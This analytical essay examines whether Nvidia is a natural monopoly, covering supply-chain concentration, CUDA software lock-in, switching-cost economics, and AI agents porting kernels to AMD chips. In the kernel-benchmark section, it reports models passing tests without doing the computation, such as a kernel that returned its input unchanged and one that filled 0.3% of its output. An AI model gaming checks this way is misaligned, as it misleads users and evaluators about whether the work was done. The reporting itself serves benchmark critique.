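Some of Nvidia's advantage here comes from experience. Its previous racks used loose internal cables that were hard to assemble, so it eliminated the cables in the Vera Rubin design. AMD had based Helios on the older racks and learned of the change too late to copy it. When each company has to learn from its own mistakes, a second supplier duplicates that learning as well as the R&D spending. The first firm to produce in volume also gets a cost advantage that shrinks as rivals gain experience.

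Sales figures may overstate how well AMD competes on cost, because it has offered Meta and OpenAI stock options as a reward for large orders. Shan and colleagues estimate that these options could be worth about 105% of what the buyers pay for their racks if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Other customers' plans are better evidence of demand. Anthropic plans to deploy two gigawatts' worth of AMD's chips, and Microsoft, which dropped AMD after an earlier generation, plans to install Helios, though Shan and colleagues expect OpenAI to be the main user of Microsoft's racks.

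Chip design therefore passes the formal test for natural monopoly, but the benefits of competition could probably justify the extra cost of having more than one designer. Nvidia's size helps it spread research costs and learn faster, though these advantages fall well short of showing that the world can afford only one accelerator designer.

### Packaging, memory and lithography

Several stages of manufacturing are more concentrated than chip design. Akimitsu calculates an HHI of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging and about 10,000 for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. TSMC has 90% of the advanced packaging market, and ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

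Akimitsu calls these stages genuine bottlenecks, since a chipmaker cannot replace packaging with more memory or do without lithography. Whether one supplier is also cheaper than several depends on how costs change with output.

Of the three, memory has the weakest case for natural monopoly. It already has three suppliers, and the largest has about 57% of the market. A memory maker that has filled one plant must build another to expand, and the second costs roughly as much as the first. Once each company is large enough to fill its plants, merging the companies would save some research spending but little on production. The high concentration index more likely reflects how hard it is to make this memory well. According to Shan and colleagues, Samsung's early version was unreliable, which contributed to Microsoft's decision to drop AMD.

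TSMC may save money by packaging chips close to where it makes the dies, and its long experience should mean that it ruins fewer of them. But it expands its packaging capacity by adding production lines, which other firms can do too. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* lists several suppliers with which Nvidia plans to expand manufacturing, including the packaging companies Amkor and Siliconware Precision. These plans are only weak evidence against a natural monopoly, because the shortage of capacity at TSMC gives Nvidia a reason to use other suppliers even if they cost more.

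TSMC's main business, fabricating the dies, is a similar case. It spent about NT$204 billion on R&D in 2024, against a cost of revenue of about NT$1,270 billion. By the calculation used for Nvidia, a second foundry that repeated all of its research would add about 14% to costs. The high price of a factory is limited evidence of natural monopoly, because TSMC already runs several advanced factories and a rival could build the next one. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, although neither has sold to outside designers as successfully as TSMC.

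Lithography is the strongest candidate for a natural monopoly. ASML spent about €4.3 billion on R&D in 2024 and had a cost of sales of about €13.8 billion. Repeating that R&D would add 24% to the total of the two, almost the same penalty as for Nvidia. But one year's R&D leaves out most of what a newcomer would have to spend. ASML and its partners took decades to make extreme-ultraviolet machines work, and a rival would have to repeat much of that effort before selling one. With only a handful of customers to share, two suppliers might each struggle to recover their costs. Lithography is therefore closer to the water company's position than anything in chip design is.

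A natural monopoly at one of these stages would not make Nvidia a natural monopoly. A railway's tracks may be too expensive to duplicate even when several companies can run trains on them. Similarly, a foundry lets chip designers share factories that none of them could afford alone. Large foundries can therefore make chip design easier to enter, as long as rivals get fair access.

### Who gets the foundry's capacity

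TSMC does not appear to keep its best technology for its largest customers. AMD places smaller orders, but it was the first company to ship a data-centre chip made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. According to Shan and colleagues, it is also the only company using a TSMC method for bonding dies on top of each other.

Nvidia has more than five times as much of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity for 2026 as AMD, but it also sells far more chips, so the split would be unequal even without favouritism. To find out whether TSMC favours Nvidia over its rivals, an authority would need TSMC's records of what each customer requested, when, at what price, and how much it received. Nvidia's size may also get it special treatment from memory makers, which redesigned their chips to reach the speed it wanted for Rubin.

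Nvidia reserves supply by promising in advance to buy it. This makes it less risky for the supplier to build a new production line, because a customer has committed to pay for the output. Nvidia gets priority over later buyers, but it may have to pay for capacity it no longer needs if demand falls.

These commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the three months to July 2026, according to Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings*, an automated comparison of Nvidia's filings. By late October they had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The October total is more than three years of Nvidia's cost of revenue at its latest rate, and more than twenty times AMD's annual cost of sales at its late-2025 rate. Not all of it reserves chip supply, since the July total also covered data-centre infrastructure.

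Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that this buying strategy denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. It says commitments rose by almost $250 billion in one quarter, mainly to secure memory. That is far more than either of the increases in Nvidia's own figures, $160 billion and $111 billion. The argument may still be right for the next year or two. If TSMC and the memory makers cannot expand quickly, anything Nvidia reserves is unavailable to AMD. But if the commitments pay for factories that would not otherwise exist, rivals may lose much less and could benefit later.

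Nvidia also pays some suppliers in advance. *Wiki/Primary documents*, an anonymous collection of notes on company filings, puts Nvidia's prepaid supply and capacity agreements at $3.5 billion in October 2025. A prepayment helps more directly than a promise because the supplier can spend the money on equipment immediately. The sum was small compared with Nvidia's later commitments, but few smaller chip designers could tie up that much cash.

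Nvidia's buying power gets it more supply and perhaps better prices. This lowers the true cost of production, as an economy of scale would, only if large, predictable orders help suppliers run their factories more efficiently. Otherwise, a discount only moves money from suppliers to Nvidia. The strategy is also risky. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, had apparently begun to doubt that it was sustainable before he left.

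### How scarcity changes the test

The calculations so far have assumed that each additional chip costs the same to make. During a shortage, that cost may rise because suppliers charge more or the chipmaker has to turn to less efficient ones. Akimitsu notes that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so more expensive gallium, a metal used in tiny amounts, hardly matters. Memory has the largest effect because it makes up about two-thirds of component costs. A 30% rise in its price would add about 20% to a chip designer's component bill.

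Nvidia expects its costs to rise. It forecasts a gross margin of 71 to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, about three percentage points lower than in the previous quarter, according to TechPowerUp. Early production of a new platform may explain part of the rise in costs. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the financial year that begins in early 2027.

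Rising unit costs can eliminate subadditivity, but only if a second firm can use capacity that the first cannot. Suppose the market needs 100 chips and each design costs 20. A production line can make 60 chips at 0.80 each, and additional chips cost 1.60 each.

| Arrangement | Design | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one line | 20 | 112 | 132 |
| Two firms sharing the same line | 40 | 112 | 152 |
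| Two firms, each with its own line | 40 | 80 | 120 |

If two firms share a line, they only add the cost of a second design. If they use separate lines, each can make 50 chips at the lower price, and their combined cost of 120 is less than that of one firm using one line. A single firm could also use both lines, but if the second line needed a different design, its total cost would also be 120, giving it no advantage over two competitors.

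The accelerator market has elements of both cases. TSMC makes AMD's main dies on its 2-nanometre lines, so they do not compete directly with Nvidia's Rubin for 3-nanometre capacity. AMD's MI455X also runs each memory pin more slowly, so AMD may be able to use memory that is too slow for Nvidia. SMIC makes Huawei's chips, so they use no TSMC capacity, although SMIC's low reported yield makes each working chip expensive.

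Other shortages affect everyone. AMD and Nvidia both need TSMC's advanced packaging, and AMD's MI455X uses about 31% more high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia's Rubin for the same peak speed. AMD also dropped plans to add up to a terabyte of slower memory to each MI455X, which Shan and colleagues attribute to tight supply. While memory is the main constraint, replacing some of Nvidia's chips with AMD's could reduce the total computing power that manufacturers can supply.

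## How CUDA ties developers and buyers to Nvidia

A chip with more memory and a higher peak speed than Nvidia's is of little use to a company whose programs won't run well on it, and CUDA is a major reason they might not. CUDA is a stack of software in which each layer relies on the one below, from the compiler up to the program that answers users' requests. Many AI developers work near the top and rarely see the lower layers, but a buyer who leaves Nvidia has to find, write or repair a replacement for each layer.

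### The stack, layer by layer

Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, describe how Meta began training its recommendation models, which choose posts and adverts for users, on AMD's MI350X as well as Nvidia's B200. They work for Meta and AMD, so they had reasons to present the move as a success, but no reason to exaggerate how much they had to fix. The table lists the main software for Nvidia and AMD chips.

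| Layer | With Nvidia's chips | With AMD's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Language and compiler | CUDA C++, nvcc | HIP and its compiler |
| Matrix arithmetic | cuBLAS | hipBLAS |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL |
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with AMD-specific code |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang | vLLM, SGLang with AMD-specific code |
| Performance analysis | Nsight | rocprofv3 |

**Language and compiler.** Nvidia's compiler turns CUDA kernels, the programs that run on the GPU itself, into code that only Nvidia's GPUs can run. CPUs have portable formats, such as Java's, that let one program run on many kinds of machine, but GPUs have no universal equivalent (*HetGPU*, 2025). To use other companies' GPUs as well, a buyer can maintain two versions of the source code or translate it, although Nvidia's licence restricts some translation of compiled programs. AMD supplies tools that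 rewrite CUDA source code in HIP, its own very similar language.

Translated code usually works but may be slow. Nvidia's chips run threads, which are single streams of instructions, in groups of 32, while AMD's MI350X uses groups of 64, so a kernel built around groups of 32 can waste part of the AMD chip. AMD's newer MI455X also uses groups of 32, but Shan and colleagues note that its instructions differ so much from its predecessor's that AMD needs new kernels for it. Nvidia's Rubin is much closer to its own predecessor, Blackwell.

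**Mathematical libraries.** Most of the computation in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which developers usually leave to a library. The library cuts each matrix into tiles and chooses a tile size that suits the chip. AMD's library used to choose by looking up earlier test results, but Meta's models contain thousands of matrix sizes, too many to test. Meta and AMD therefore wrote a program that predicts the best tile size from the chip's speed and cache sizes. Nvidia's library still did better on irregular matrix sizes, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its maturity.

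Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. *HCCL* (2026), a paper on the communication library for Meta's own chips, calls Nvidia's NCCL the de facto standard for this. AMD's RCCL extends NCCL's design, as *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) explains, and accepts compatible commands, so developers may hardly have to change their code. But the library's internals still need adapting to AMD's hardware. One fast method wrote data in blocks of 128 bytes, but AMD's chips handle memory in lines of 64, so every block spanned two lines. Meta and AMD replaced it with a method that uses 64-byte packets, which doubled the speed of some operations.

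**Frameworks.** PyTorch lets researchers write models in Python without writing any CUDA. The same program can run on Nvidia or AMD chips, but PyTorch's compiler, which merges several operations into one kernel, follows rules that engineers refined for years on Nvidia's hardware. Zhang and colleagues had to change those rules and add new tile shapes for AMD's chips. New chips also need new support. According to Shan and colleagues, PyTorch's maintainers accepted code for AMD's MI455X in July 2026 without any automated testing on the chip.

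**Serving engines.** A serving engine groups requests from many users and manages the memory that each conversation needs. AMD's chips work with the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, but optimisations that work separately sometimes fail together. Shan and colleagues found that, before March 2026, combining two optimisations on AMD's chips made the model DeepSeek-R1 score close to zero on a mathematics test. It scored above 95% with one of them switched off. That bug has since been fixed, but a buyer moving to a less mature system has to test for similar ones.

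Engineers need debugging tools to find out why a job is slow or has gone wrong. AMD's monitoring tools lagged behind Nvidia's, so Meta added its own measurements. Meta also wrote a check for silent data corruption, in which a chip produces a wrong result without crashing. The check caught more than twice as much corruption as AMD's tool.

Engineers who can get the best performance out of Nvidia GPUs must learn how AMD's caches, tools and faults differ before they can do the same on AMD's. AMD is also short of engineers and computing capacity for this work. Shan and colleagues attribute most of MoRI, AMD's software for moving data between machines, to five or six engineers. They also estimate that AMD's developers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity available to Nvidia's.

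### Old code, other developers and matched hardware

To switch to another supplier's chips, a company with years of CUDA code has to pay to rewrite and retest it. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of switching cost. A buyer pays a learning cost only once, because after learning a second system it can return to the first for nothing. Other costs, such as the cost of returning rented equipment, recur with every switch. Much of the cost of porting software is a learning cost, so a company that has ported its code can play two suppliers against each other, provided it keeps both versions working.

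A start-up has no old code to rewrite, but it may choose Nvidia because so many other developers have. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) shows how this network effect grows through a study of llama.cpp, a free program for running AI models on a user's own computer. By March 2026, its code for Nvidia's GPUs had received about 800 accepted contributions, nearly twice as many as its code for Apple's chips. Nvidia's engineers made a minority of them, and the most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology working in a personal capacity. Each improvement makes Nvidia's chips more useful at little cost to Nvidia.

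Home computers are a different market from data centres, so these counts are only indirect evidence about accelerators. They do show that a rival can benefit from work done for Nvidia's chips if its software is similar enough to CUDA. AMD and the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads added short files to llama.cpp that replace CUDA's function names with their own when the program compiles. Their chips can then run much of the code that other people wrote for Nvidia's.

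A start-up that could get equally good software for every chip might still prefer Nvidia's hardware. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, trained a model using AMD's MI300X GPUs and AMD's network cards. They found that most deep-learning software assumes that a switch connects the GPUs in a server, as in Nvidia's systems. With a switch, even two GPUs can exchange data at full speed. The MI300X has a separate link to each of the other seven GPUs instead, and each link carries 64 gigabytes a second. When *n* GPUs work together, each therefore gets

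(*n* − 1) × 64 gigabytes a second,

which is 64 for a pair and 448 for all eight. Anthony and colleagues' solution was to split a task across all eight GPUs or not to split it at all. AMD's Helios rack removes this particular problem because it has switches.

Connections between servers can also favour particular hardware. Some software for large models lets a GPU send data directly through the network card, but only certain cards support this. *NCCL EP* (2026) describes an alternative that passes instructions through the CPU. This method also works with Amazon's and Broadcom's networking, but each message takes longer.

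Matched hardware is only partly a form of lock-in. A buyer faces a switching cost if it keeps buying Nvidia's chips because the switches and cables it already owns don't work with other chips, but a buyer that chooses Nvidia's rack because it is faster is choosing a better product.

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) illustrates the depth of CUDA's lock-in with an argument that actually describes a performance advantage. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that rivals' chips would cost too much to use even if they were free. A data centre has a limited power supply, so if Nvidia's system produces twice as much text per watt, an operator that chooses a rival gives up half its potential revenue, which could be worth more than the chips. A buyer with no CUDA code would also choose Nvidia for this reason, and would switch once a rival became more efficient.

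The argument also depends on power being the main constraint. Zhang and colleagues say that Nvidia's B200 does more work per watt than AMD's MI350X, but power is a small part of the total cost of owning either chip. Meta therefore bases its purchases on total cost, which is lower for AMD. A company that cannot get more electricity might prefer the B200.

### Low prices early, high prices later

Farrell and Klemperer begin with two identical firms and one customer, who buys a unit in each of two periods. A unit costs *c*₁ to make in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer *s*. In the second period, the firm that made the first sale can charge just under *c*₂ + *s* and keep the customer, because its rival cannot profitably charge less than *c*₂. Both firms foresee this profit and compete for it, so the price in the first period falls to *c*₁ − *s*.

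If each unit costs $25 to make and switching suppliers costs $10, the customer pays $15 for the first unit and $35 for the second. The total is $50, the cost of making both units. In this simple case, the switching cost changes when the customer pays but not the total.

The result depends on competition for the first sale, and Nvidia had no equal rival for most of its early AI customers. It did give CUDA away long before AI brought in much money, which is similar to offering a low opening price. But an average gross margin of about 75% suggests that few new customers get a bargain today. One reason may be that a seller often has to charge new and existing customers similar prices, so it settles on a price between the low one that would attract new customers and the high one that existing customers would accept. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs are, on balance, more likely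 to raise prices than to lower them.

Switching costs can also make it easier for a rival to enter on a small scale. If Nvidia cut its prices to win new customers, it might earn less from existing ones who would have stayed anyway, so it may leave some new business to a small rival. Winning over Nvidia's existing customers is much harder. Farrell and Klemperer cite Shane Greenstein's 1993 study of US government mainframe purchases in the 1970s, which found that agencies tended to buy again from the same supplier, even after accounting for other reasons that supplier might have suited them.

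### Why developers gather on one platform

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled network effects in a 1985 article. In their model, buyers care how many other people will choose the same product but have to guess the number, and their guesses can be self-fulfilling. Suppose ten developers are choosing between two platforms. Without other users, platform A is worth 10 to each developer and platform B is worth 12. Each developer also gains 1 for every other developer on the same platform.

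If they all expect A to win, A is worth 19 to each of them and B only 12, so they all choose A. If they all expect B to win, B is worth 21 and A only 10. Either result is stable, although everyone would be better off with B.

Katz and Shapiro also found that a firm with a large network or a strong reputation tends to oppose compatibility because it would have to share its advantage, while smaller firms tend to want it. Nvidia's record is mixed. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia said in 2025 that it would not help AMD adapt AMD's communication library to a planned redesign of NCCL, Nvidia's own communication library. But in June 2026 Nvidia accepted AMD's code into NIXL, a library that moves data between machines during inference.

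Nvidia also contributes to software meant for every brand of chip. Lee and colleagues found that Nvidia made about half the contributions to llama.cpp's code for Vulkan, an open standard that works on many GPUs. One contribution added a feature that only Nvidia's hardware supports. This may simply be the best way to make Nvidia's chips run faster, but it also makes the open alternative less neutral between brands.

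Brian Arthur's 1989 article on increasing returns added the role of chance. In his model, developers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each new user makes a platform more attractive to the next. Suppose half the developers prefer platform A and half prefer platform B, each by 2 points, and every user adds 0.1 points to a platform's value. Once A is more than 20 users ahead, even developers who prefer B will choose A. An early run of developers who happen to prefer A can therefore decide which platform wins.

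Luck played a smaller part in CUDA's history than in Arthur's basic model, where platforms have no owner to invest in them or cut their prices. Nvidia spent years building libraries before most AI developers needed them. Farrell and Klemperer call a network with an owner "sponsored". The owner can offer good terms to attract important early users, expecting to profit from later ones.

### When a lasting standard is simply good

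*The Fable of the Keys*, a 1990 article by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, challenged the standard example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Much of the evidence that August Dvorak's keyboard was faster came from a poorly controlled US Navy test in which Dvorak may have been involved. A government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining QWERTY typists on Dvorak's keyboard. QWERTY may have lasted because it was good enough that replacing it was not worth the trouble.

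Liebowitz and Margolis later argued that lock-in is a market failure only if people passed over an alternative they could have known was better and could have adopted at a reasonable cost. This is a demanding test for CUDA's critics. OpenCL, an open standard from 2008, was designed to let the same code run on different companies' GPUs, but AI developers mostly stayed with CUDA, perhaps because it was easier to use and had better libraries.

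Customers can overpay even for the best platform if leaving it is expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis's reasoning suggests a limit on this, because a rival can profit by paying Nvidia's customers to switch if Nvidia charges too much. AMD's stock options for Meta and OpenAI look like such a payment, but universities and small AI companies cannot place orders large enough to earn them.

### The fleet size at which leaving pays

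Suppose a company would have to spend $30 million to port its software to a rival's chips, and would save $5,000 on each chip it bought. The number of chips at which it breaks even is

porting cost / saving per chip = $30,000,000 / $5,000 = 6,000.

A company that needs more than 6,000 chips should switch. If porting cost $3 million, switching would pay above 600 chips.

The saving also depends on the rival chip's performance. If Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip and the rival charges $25,000 for one that is 10% slower, the buyer needs ten of the rival's chips to replace nine of Nvidia's. The buyer saves about $2,200 for each Nvidia chip replaced, and the break-even point for a $30 million port rises to 13,500 Nvidia chips. If the rival's chip is a sixth slower, the saving disappears and no fleet is large enough to recover the cost of the port, so a slower chip can deter even large buyers,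 whereas the one-off cost alone mainly deters small ones.

Maintenance adds to the cost, because a company's models and its suppliers' chips keep changing. If maintaining a second version of the software cost another $6 million a year for four years, the break-even point in the original example would rise from 6,000 to 10,800.

The same arithmetic limits how much extra switching costs let Nvidia charge. To avoid a one-off porting cost of $30 million, a company buying 10,000 chips would pay up to $3,000 extra for each, but one buying 100,000 would pay at most $300. At a 75% gross margin, a $30,000 chip brings in $22,500 more than its direct cost. For the largest buyers, the porting cost could explain only a tiny part of that margin. Better performance, shortages, continuing software costs or a lack of cheap rivals would have to explain the rest.

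Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, may lower the cost of porting CUDA code. Zhang and colleagues used them to compile translated code and fix the errors until it worked. Agents also wrote substitutes for CUDA libraries that AMD lacked. But Bing Xu, who sold a chip-software start-up to Nvidia, argues in The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* that checking the code is now the main bottleneck.

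If porting is mostly a fixed cost, large buyers should leave Nvidia first. Those leaving so far tend to be large. Meta, for example, trains on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350Xs. Purchases like this are better evidence for the prediction than Google's use of its own TPUs, because only a very large company can afford to design a chip. But large buyers' discounts and AMD's stock options could produce the same pattern.

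Smaller buyers may find it easier to follow Meta because it contributed its improvements to PyTorch, ROCm and Triton, a language for writing kernels for several makes of GPU. A start-up can use that work without paying for it again. But Meta has also built its own replacement for NCCL, which *NCCL EP* describes as having limited availability outside the company.

### Amazon's attempt to move its customers

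Amazon had to persuade its cloud customers to use Trainium and Inferentia, its own training and inference chips. In 2024, Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* described confidential company documents that repeatedly named CUDA as the biggest obstacle. Among Amazon's largest cloud customers in 2023, Trainium use was 0.5% of Nvidia GPU use, and Inferentia use was 2.7%.

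According to one document, the state of Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA, "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA". Meta, Netflix and others would not consider Trainium for training unless Neuron supported fully sharded data parallel, a training method that divides a model's weights among many chips. A missing feature like this can stop even a customer large enough to afford a $30 million port from switching.

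When Amazon did not have enough Nvidia GPUs to meet demand, some of its largest customers would not accept Amazon's own chips instead. This delayed services and put millions of dollars in revenue at risk. It suggests that many customers did not regard Amazon's chips as close substitutes for Nvidia's, even when the alternative was to wait.

CUDA may not have been the only reason. Some customers told Amazon that Inferentia was slower and less cost-effective than Nvidia's GPUs. Snowflake, a data company, trained its Arctic model on Nvidia chips rented from Amazon. Its chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that the company had designed Arctic around CUDA and that switching risked unexpected results, but also that Nvidia might be years ahead in performance and cost. Internal documents are more credible than a public complaint to a regulator, though a chip team may find it easier to blame a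 rival's software than its own product.

Anthropic has since become a very large customer for Amazon's Trainium chips. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel et al., 2025) describes plans for Trainium sites that will use several gigawatts of power. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, and accounts differ on whether the investment required Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. Business Insider reported that it did, while two people told Semafor that Anthropic's agreement to use the chips was separate from Amazon's decision to invest. Anthropic had already trained earlier versions of Claude on both Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it probably depended less on CUDA than Snowflake did.

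## What it costs to move AI software to another chip

The more it costs a buyer to leave CUDA, the more locked in the buyer is. A company can translate its CUDA code, run the code through a compatibility layer, write in a language or framework that works on several makes of chip, or have AI agents write the low-level code. Any of these can get a program running on a new chip. It takes more work to make the program fast and to make sure its answers are right, and the second task may now be the most expensive part of the move.

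### Translating CUDA code

AMD (2026) offers two tools, collectively called HIPIFY, for converting CUDA source code to HIP. The simpler one, hipify-perl, searches the text for CUDA names and replaces them. It is quick, but it does not analyse the program, so a person has to check more of the result. The other, hipify-clang, uses a compiler to analyse the code before converting it. Both are most useful at the start of a project, when a company wants to know which parts of its code will convert automatically and which will need an engineer.

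HIP code can also run on Nvidia's chips, so a company can test the translated program on the GPUs it already owns before buying any from AMD, and afterwards maintain one version of the code instead of two.

In AMD's own test, up to 81% of a 659-line signal-processing program stayed the same after conversion, so at least about 125 lines changed. The test ran on a PC processor, and a large company's AI software is far longer. The test measured how much code changed, but not how fast the converted program ran.

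Directly translated code runs slower than code tuned for the new chip. Zhang and colleagues, who moved Meta's recommendation models to AMD's MI350X, started from translated code. For one model, they then made training 1.5 times as fast by tuning the kernels and using the chip's larger memory. Without those changes, Meta would have needed 50% more chips to train that model in the same time.

ZLUDA and SCALE let a company keep its code in CUDA and run it on AMD GPUs. ZLUDA, an open-source project, works on compiled programs, so the user does not need the source code. Many of these programs contain PTX, an intermediate code that Nvidia's driver converts into instructions for the GPU in the machine. ZLUDA takes the driver's place and converts the PTX into instructions for an AMD GPU. SCALE, a compiler from the British company Spectral Compute, accepts the same source files as Nvidia's compiler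 but produces programs for AMD's chips.

Both spare the buyer a rewrite, although Nvidia's licence may restrict some uses. Their developers have to keep up with each feature Nvidia adds to CUDA, and the translated programs may still run slowly.

### Portable languages and frameworks

A programmer who writes a kernel in CUDA decides what each thread does. In Triton, a language from OpenAI, the programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data, and the compiler divides the work among threads. The same Triton kernel can run on Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but it needs different settings to run fast on each. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a unit that fetches data in the background, so kernels do well when they load data four to seven steps ahead. AMD's MI350X has no such unit, and loading about two steps ahead works better.

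Zhang and colleagues tuned these settings for one important Triton kernel on the MI350X and cut its running time from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds, which made it faster than the same kernel on Nvidia's B200. Before the tuning, the portable code had run at 40% of the speed it reached afterward.

Frameworks such as PyTorch hide even more of the hardware. To run on Google's TPUs, PyTorch relies on a compiler called XLA to convert each function. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well this worked at the time. They chose 63 to 65 functions each from PyTorch and from Google's TensorFlow and JAX, including the most popular functions and a random selection of the rest. They ran each function's tests on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation TPU.

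| Framework | Functions passing all tests on the GPU | Functions passing all tests on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 57% |
| TensorFlow | 78% | 71% |
| JAX | 98% | 97% |

Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. The most popular functions were no more portable than the obscure ones. A real model may slow down less than these tests suggest, because the tests were short and XLA has to compile a program before running it, a delay that hardly matters in a job lasting weeks.

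Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and JAX functions moved easily between the two chips. Developers using JAX could therefore choose either chip, while those using PyTorch had to make many fixes to switch. The study used software from 2022 and 2023, so its percentages are out of date.

### How well AI models write kernels

*KernelBench* (2025) is the standard test of whether AI models can write this low-level code. Each model receives a piece of PyTorch code and has to write a faster version using its own kernels. The 250 problems range from single operations to whole neural networks. In early 2025, the models tested beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

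Models have improved quickly since then. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, September 2026) tested five set-ups on 56 of the single-operation problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of them, against 30.4% for the best open-weight model. On 22 problems, GPT-5.6's kernel was also faster than PyTorch, typically by about a quarter. Systems that let a model test and revise its work do better still. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists three such systems that are reported to have written correct kernels for every problem in one part of KernelBench.

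Models also learned to pass tests without doing the required computation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that required a kernel to replace negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5's kernel returned its input unchanged, but it passed because the test inputs contained no negative numbers, and it ran 374 times as fast as PyTorch's.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues added inputs that were negative, larger or much smaller, and compared the kernels with a faster PyTorch setting that users can switch on with one line of code. They gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem. GPT-5.5 did best and still solved at least 96% of the problems at every level of difficulty. But its average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 under the old rules to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than the code they replaced. Unlike an agent, the models could not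 measure a kernel and then improve it.

Agarwal and colleagues found a different flaw in KernelBench's grading. It accepts any output within a fixed distance of the right answer, and in a few problems the right answers are so close to zero that a kernel can pass by doing almost nothing. One kernel that filled in 0.3% of its output was scored as 283 times as fast as PyTorch. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible.

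KernelBench is an imperfect guide to porting because most of these results come from Nvidia's chips, where the model's code is compared with Nvidia's own libraries. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) is a better guide because it sets the same tasks for several platforms and gives the model instructions and a worked example for each.

The comparison with Nvidia's libraries also affects how much a better kernel is worth. If an operation takes a share *s* of a program's running time and a new kernel makes it *k* times as fast, the program saves

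*s* × (1 − 1/*k*)

of its time. A kernel that is 1.235 times as fast, the median in Agarwal and colleagues' tests, saves 0.6% if the operation takes 3% of the time. When they profiled two language models answering requests, 80 to 86% of the time went on matrix multiplication and attention, for which Nvidia's GPUs already have excellent kernels. They estimated that new kernels for everything else would save only 1 to 2.5%.

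Someone also has to supply excellent kernels for an unfamiliar chip. Even on the MI350X, Zhang and colleagues at Meta found that matrix multiplication took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as on the B200, partly because the MI350X lacks hardware for one number format. If a program spent 80% of its time on operations that took 1.3 times as long on the new chip, it would take 24% longer overall. A few kernels therefore determine much of a port's performance, and they are the hardest to write well.

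### Agents that port whole systems

Meta provides the best-documented case of agents doing this work in production. Engineers gave the agents a library of tuning rules for AMD's chips, and the agents measured a kernel, found what was slowing it down and applied the matching rule. One attention kernel ran half as fast on the MI350X as on the B200 because many threads kept adding to the same numbers in memory and had to wait for one another. An agent recognised this pattern and rewrote the kernel so that each group of threads added up its own total first. The kernel's running time on the MI350X fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, which made it 15 to 20% faster there than on the B200.

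Across dozens of kernels, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time and cut development time to about a tenth. Some of the rules also worked on Meta's own chips, so the company did not have to start from scratch for each make of chip.

Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the start-up Infinity, said his team had used AI agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours, according to The Next Web. Nvidia took almost two decades to develop CUDA. Nixon's account does not establish how many of CUDA's functions the new software covers, how fast it runs or whether customers depend on it. Software for one company's chip and a few models can be far smaller than CUDA.

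Anthropic had a similar experience with AMD's MI355X. In July 2026 its head of compute, Tom Brown, told an AMD conference that he had expected moving Anthropic's inference software to be a big project. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that one engineer instead set Claude to work on a single rack and left it running over a weekend. By Monday, Anthropic had a chart showing that the performance of one of its leading models was rising steadily.

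A more detailed claim followed in November, perhaps about the same port. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that the time needed for the software work fell from as much as 12 months to about three days, and that Claude Mythos Preview wrote almost all the kernels on its own. According to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), Anthropic told investors this ahead of its stock-market listing, and one internal model reached a usable level of performance in the three days.

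The work covered only prefill (prompt processing), and decode needs different kernels. "Usable" could also mean performance well below what the chip can do. The 12 months is Anthropic's estimate of how long the job would once have taken, since nobody did the same port by hand for comparison.

Both AMD and Anthropic gain from the story. Constantin (2026) reports in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* that AMD will invest up to $5 billion in the company and use Claude to speed up the development of ROCm. Anthropic also sells Claude as a coding tool. Anthropic's plan to install two gigawatts of AMD's chips is stronger evidence than a conference talk, because it would be a costly mistake if the software did not work, though AMD's investment offsets some of that risk.

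Those two gigawatts will be Helios racks, whose MI455X chips need new kernels. Agents may help most with this kind of repeated work. A company that uses two suppliers has to port its software again for each generation of chips, and if each port takes days instead of months, keeping the second supplier becomes much cheaper.

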